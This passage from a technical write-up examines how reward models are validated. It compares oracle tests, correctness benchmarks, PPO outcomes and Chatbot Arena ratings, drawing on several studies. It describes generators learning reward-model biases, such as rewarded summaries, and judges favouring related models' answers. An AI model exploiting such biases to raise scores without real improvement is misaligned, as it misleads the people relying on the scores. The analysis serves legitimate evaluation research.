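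Suppose a reward model adds 0.2 to the score of any answer that ends with a summary, regardless of the answer's quality. These answers will win more of the training pairs, and DPO might raise their share of the generator's output from 50 to 80 percent. The average score would then rise by $0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.06$ even if the answers did not improve. As with the brightness score, a bias that the generator can learn makes the test easier to pass without making the reward model more accurate.

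Language models used as judges have a related problem called preference leakage. *CHARM* (Zhu, Tan and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Li and colleagues which found that exposure to synthetic data can lead such judges to favour their own answers and those of closely related models. A model trained on a judge's text or labels may pick up features that the judge later rewards.

#### Changing the evaluator

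Berdoz and colleagues got different results when they changed the evaluator. For each of two datasets, Skywork and Nectar, they compared AAD with greedy decoding on AlpacaEval prompts, using both GPT-4 and a reward model trained on that dataset as evaluators. The table shows how often AAD won.

| Generator | Skywork: reward model | Skywork: GPT-4 | Nectar: reward model | Nectar: GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
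| Llama 3B | 72% | 76% | 98% | 76% |
| Llama 8B | 78% | 77% | 99% | 76% |
| Qwen 0.6B | 66% | 73% | 84% | 44% |
| Qwen 4B | 74% | 75% | 85% | 54% |

On Skywork, the reward model's and GPT-4's figures differ by at most 7 percentage points. On Nectar, the reward model's figures are 22 to 40 points higher, and the two evaluators rank the methods differently for the smallest Qwen model.

The Nectar reward model learned from the same dataset as the generators, and AAD deliberately exaggerates what a generator learned from it. Quirks that both learned from that dataset could therefore explain the gap. But the Skywork reward model also shared its dataset with the generators and showed no such gap, so sharing preference data is evidently not enough to produce a large bias. GPT-4 may also have been biased.

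### Tasks with correct answers

Testing on questions with objectively right or wrong answers avoids part of this problem. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models on seven benchmarks that included mathematics, programming and factual questions. For each prompt, a Tulu model wrote 16 answers and the reward model chose one. They scored each reward model by the quality of the answers it chose.

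This is half of the labelling step in the inpainting study, and it tests the choice directly, before anyone trains a generator. The results had a correlation of 0.87 with accuracy on RewardBench 2, where the reward model usually has to pick the one correct answer out of four.

The correlation did not hold in training. Malik and colleagues used 17 of their own reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, and measured its average score on nine tasks, which was 54.1 before PPO.

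| Reward model's base and preference data | Number | RewardBench 2 | Choosing from 16 answers | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu base, data including Tulu's | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tulu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama base, data including Tulu's | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu base, reversed Tulu labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

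The Llama-based reward models were the best at choosing answers, but most of them were less effective for training the Tulu generator than the other reward models with normal labels. The most accurate reward model, at 72.9, barely improved the generator, while one with an accuracy of 49.8 raised its score to 60.2. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to copy the recipe for a good reward model and apply it to a model from their generator's own family, instead of taking the top model from a leaderboard.

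Other accuracy measures did no better. Malik and colleagues also report results on PPE (Preference Proxy Evaluations), a benchmark by Frick and colleagues. One part of PPE uses people's choices between chatbot answers, and the other uses right and wrong answers from five standard tests.

The published scores for the 14 reward models with normal labels give a rank correlation between accuracy and the PPO result of −0.72 for RewardBench 2, −0.61 for the correctness part of PPE and −0.22 for its human preference part. The negative values come mainly from the contrast between related and unrelated reward models, so they don't mean that higher accuracy worsens the PPO result. The PPO results hardly vary among the nine reward models in the first row.

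These results come from PPO rather than DPO, and each figure is from the best intermediate checkpoint. Even so, they give reason to doubt that a failed oracle test means the reward model is inaccurate. An accurate reward model can choose well among finished answers and still provide a poor training signal for a particular generator.

The reversed labels show the opposite danger. The worst of these reward models picked the correct answer only 6.1 percent of the time, far below the 25 percent expected from guessing among four answers. Training with it lowered the generator's task score from 54.1 to 38.0. Malik and colleagues don't report whether the reward model scored the generator higher after training, which is what PPO optimizes for. If it did, this reward model would pass an oracle test even though the generator lost 16 points on real tasks.

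### Comparison with human rankings

Many prompts have no single correct answer, so Zhu and colleagues turned to Chatbot Arena, a platform where people compare answers from two language models. The platform converts these votes into Elo ratings, a system that predicts how often one model should beat another:

$$P(O) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\mathrm{Elo}_R - \mathrm{Elo}_O)/400}}.$$

Here $O$ is the model being tested and $R$ is a reference model. For example, a model rated 50 points below the reference should win about 43 percent of comparisons.

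Zhu and colleagues had five reward models score many language models' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts. Average scores correlated strongly with the Arena ratings, so the reward models were broadly right about which language models people prefer. But some language models scored far higher than their ratings would predict, including Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which sometimes outscored much stronger models. The overrated models had all gone through preference training, often with labels from language models, which Zhu and colleagues suspect caused the bias.

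A reward model can pass an oracle test by overrating a preference-trained generator, so the test can't detect this error. Human ratings can, because they give an estimate of how large the gain should be.

To measure the error, Zhu and colleagues compare the win rate $\hat P(O)$ implied by the reward model with the rate $P(O)$ implied by the ratings:

$$\mathrm{MD} = \left|\frac{\hat P(O) - P(O)}{\max\{P(O),\, 1 - P(O)\}}\right|.$$

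If the ratings give 43 percent and the reward model gives 80 percent, the mismatch degree is about 0.65. The mismatch degree was calculated for five reward models on the comparison between Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO and GPT-4o-mini. RM-Bench measures how often a reward model picks the better answer.

| Reward model | Mismatch degree | RM-Bench score | After training on its own labels | After training on corrected labels |
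|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 0.639 | 69.9 | 70.0 | 71.5 |
| FsfairX | 0.554 | 67.7 | 67.6 | 68.5 |
| Mistral | 0.528 | 64.7 | 65.2 | 65.2 |
| GRM | 0.508 | 67.9 | 68.4 | 69.0 |
| BTRM | 0.162 | 66.3 | 65.8 | 66.0 |

Skywork was the most accurate of the five on RM-Bench but also the furthest from the human ratings on this pair. HPSv2 showed a similar combination in the inpainting study.

However, the mismatch degree depends on how widely a reward model spreads its scores, because it converts score gaps into probabilities. A constant gap of 2 implies a win rate of 88 percent, but halving all the scores would lower that to 73 percent without changing the ranking. BTRM's low mismatch degree could partly reflect a narrow range of scores.

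The last two columns of the table come from an attempt to repair the bias. For 20,000 prompts, Zhu and colleagues had each reward model label pairs of answers from the two language models. They then subtracted a constant from the scores of the overrated model's answers so that the average win rate matched the Arena ratings, and relabelled the pairs. Training on the corrected labels raised the RM-Bench score by 0.74 points on average. Training on the uncorrected labels raised it by only 0.1, as one might expect, since a reward model's own labels contain no outside information about its mistakes.

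#### Average scores and individual preferences

Forty people also compared some of the generators from Berdoz and colleagues, making 502 judgements on answers from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model trained on Skywork data. Their ratings imply that the DPO-trained generator would beat the starting generator about 62 percent of the time, which indicates that DPO helped, as the reward model's scores do.

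The evaluating reward model's scores and the human rankings differ on best-of-2 sampling from the DPO-trained generator, in which a reward model trained on less data chooses between two answers. The evaluating reward model gave the chosen answers a higher average score than greedy DPO answers, but people ranked them last of the five methods, slightly below the starting generator's answers. The exact order near the bottom is uncertain. If the judgements were spread evenly over the ten pairings, each pairing had only about 50, with a margin of error of around 14 percentage points.

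Part of the disagreement may come from averaging. In the version trained with adapters, the reward model gave best-of-2 a higher average score than greedy DPO (9.04 versus 8.45). Yet when it compared individual answers, AAD beat best-of-2 slightly more often than it beat greedy DPO (74 versus 72 percent). The version with all weights trained shows the same reversal, with average scores of 11.71 and 11.5 and AAD win rates of 63 and 61 percent. The differences are small, but they are consistent with a few very high scores raising best-of-2's average while its typical answer is no better. An oracle test based only on average scores can't distinguish this from a general improvement.
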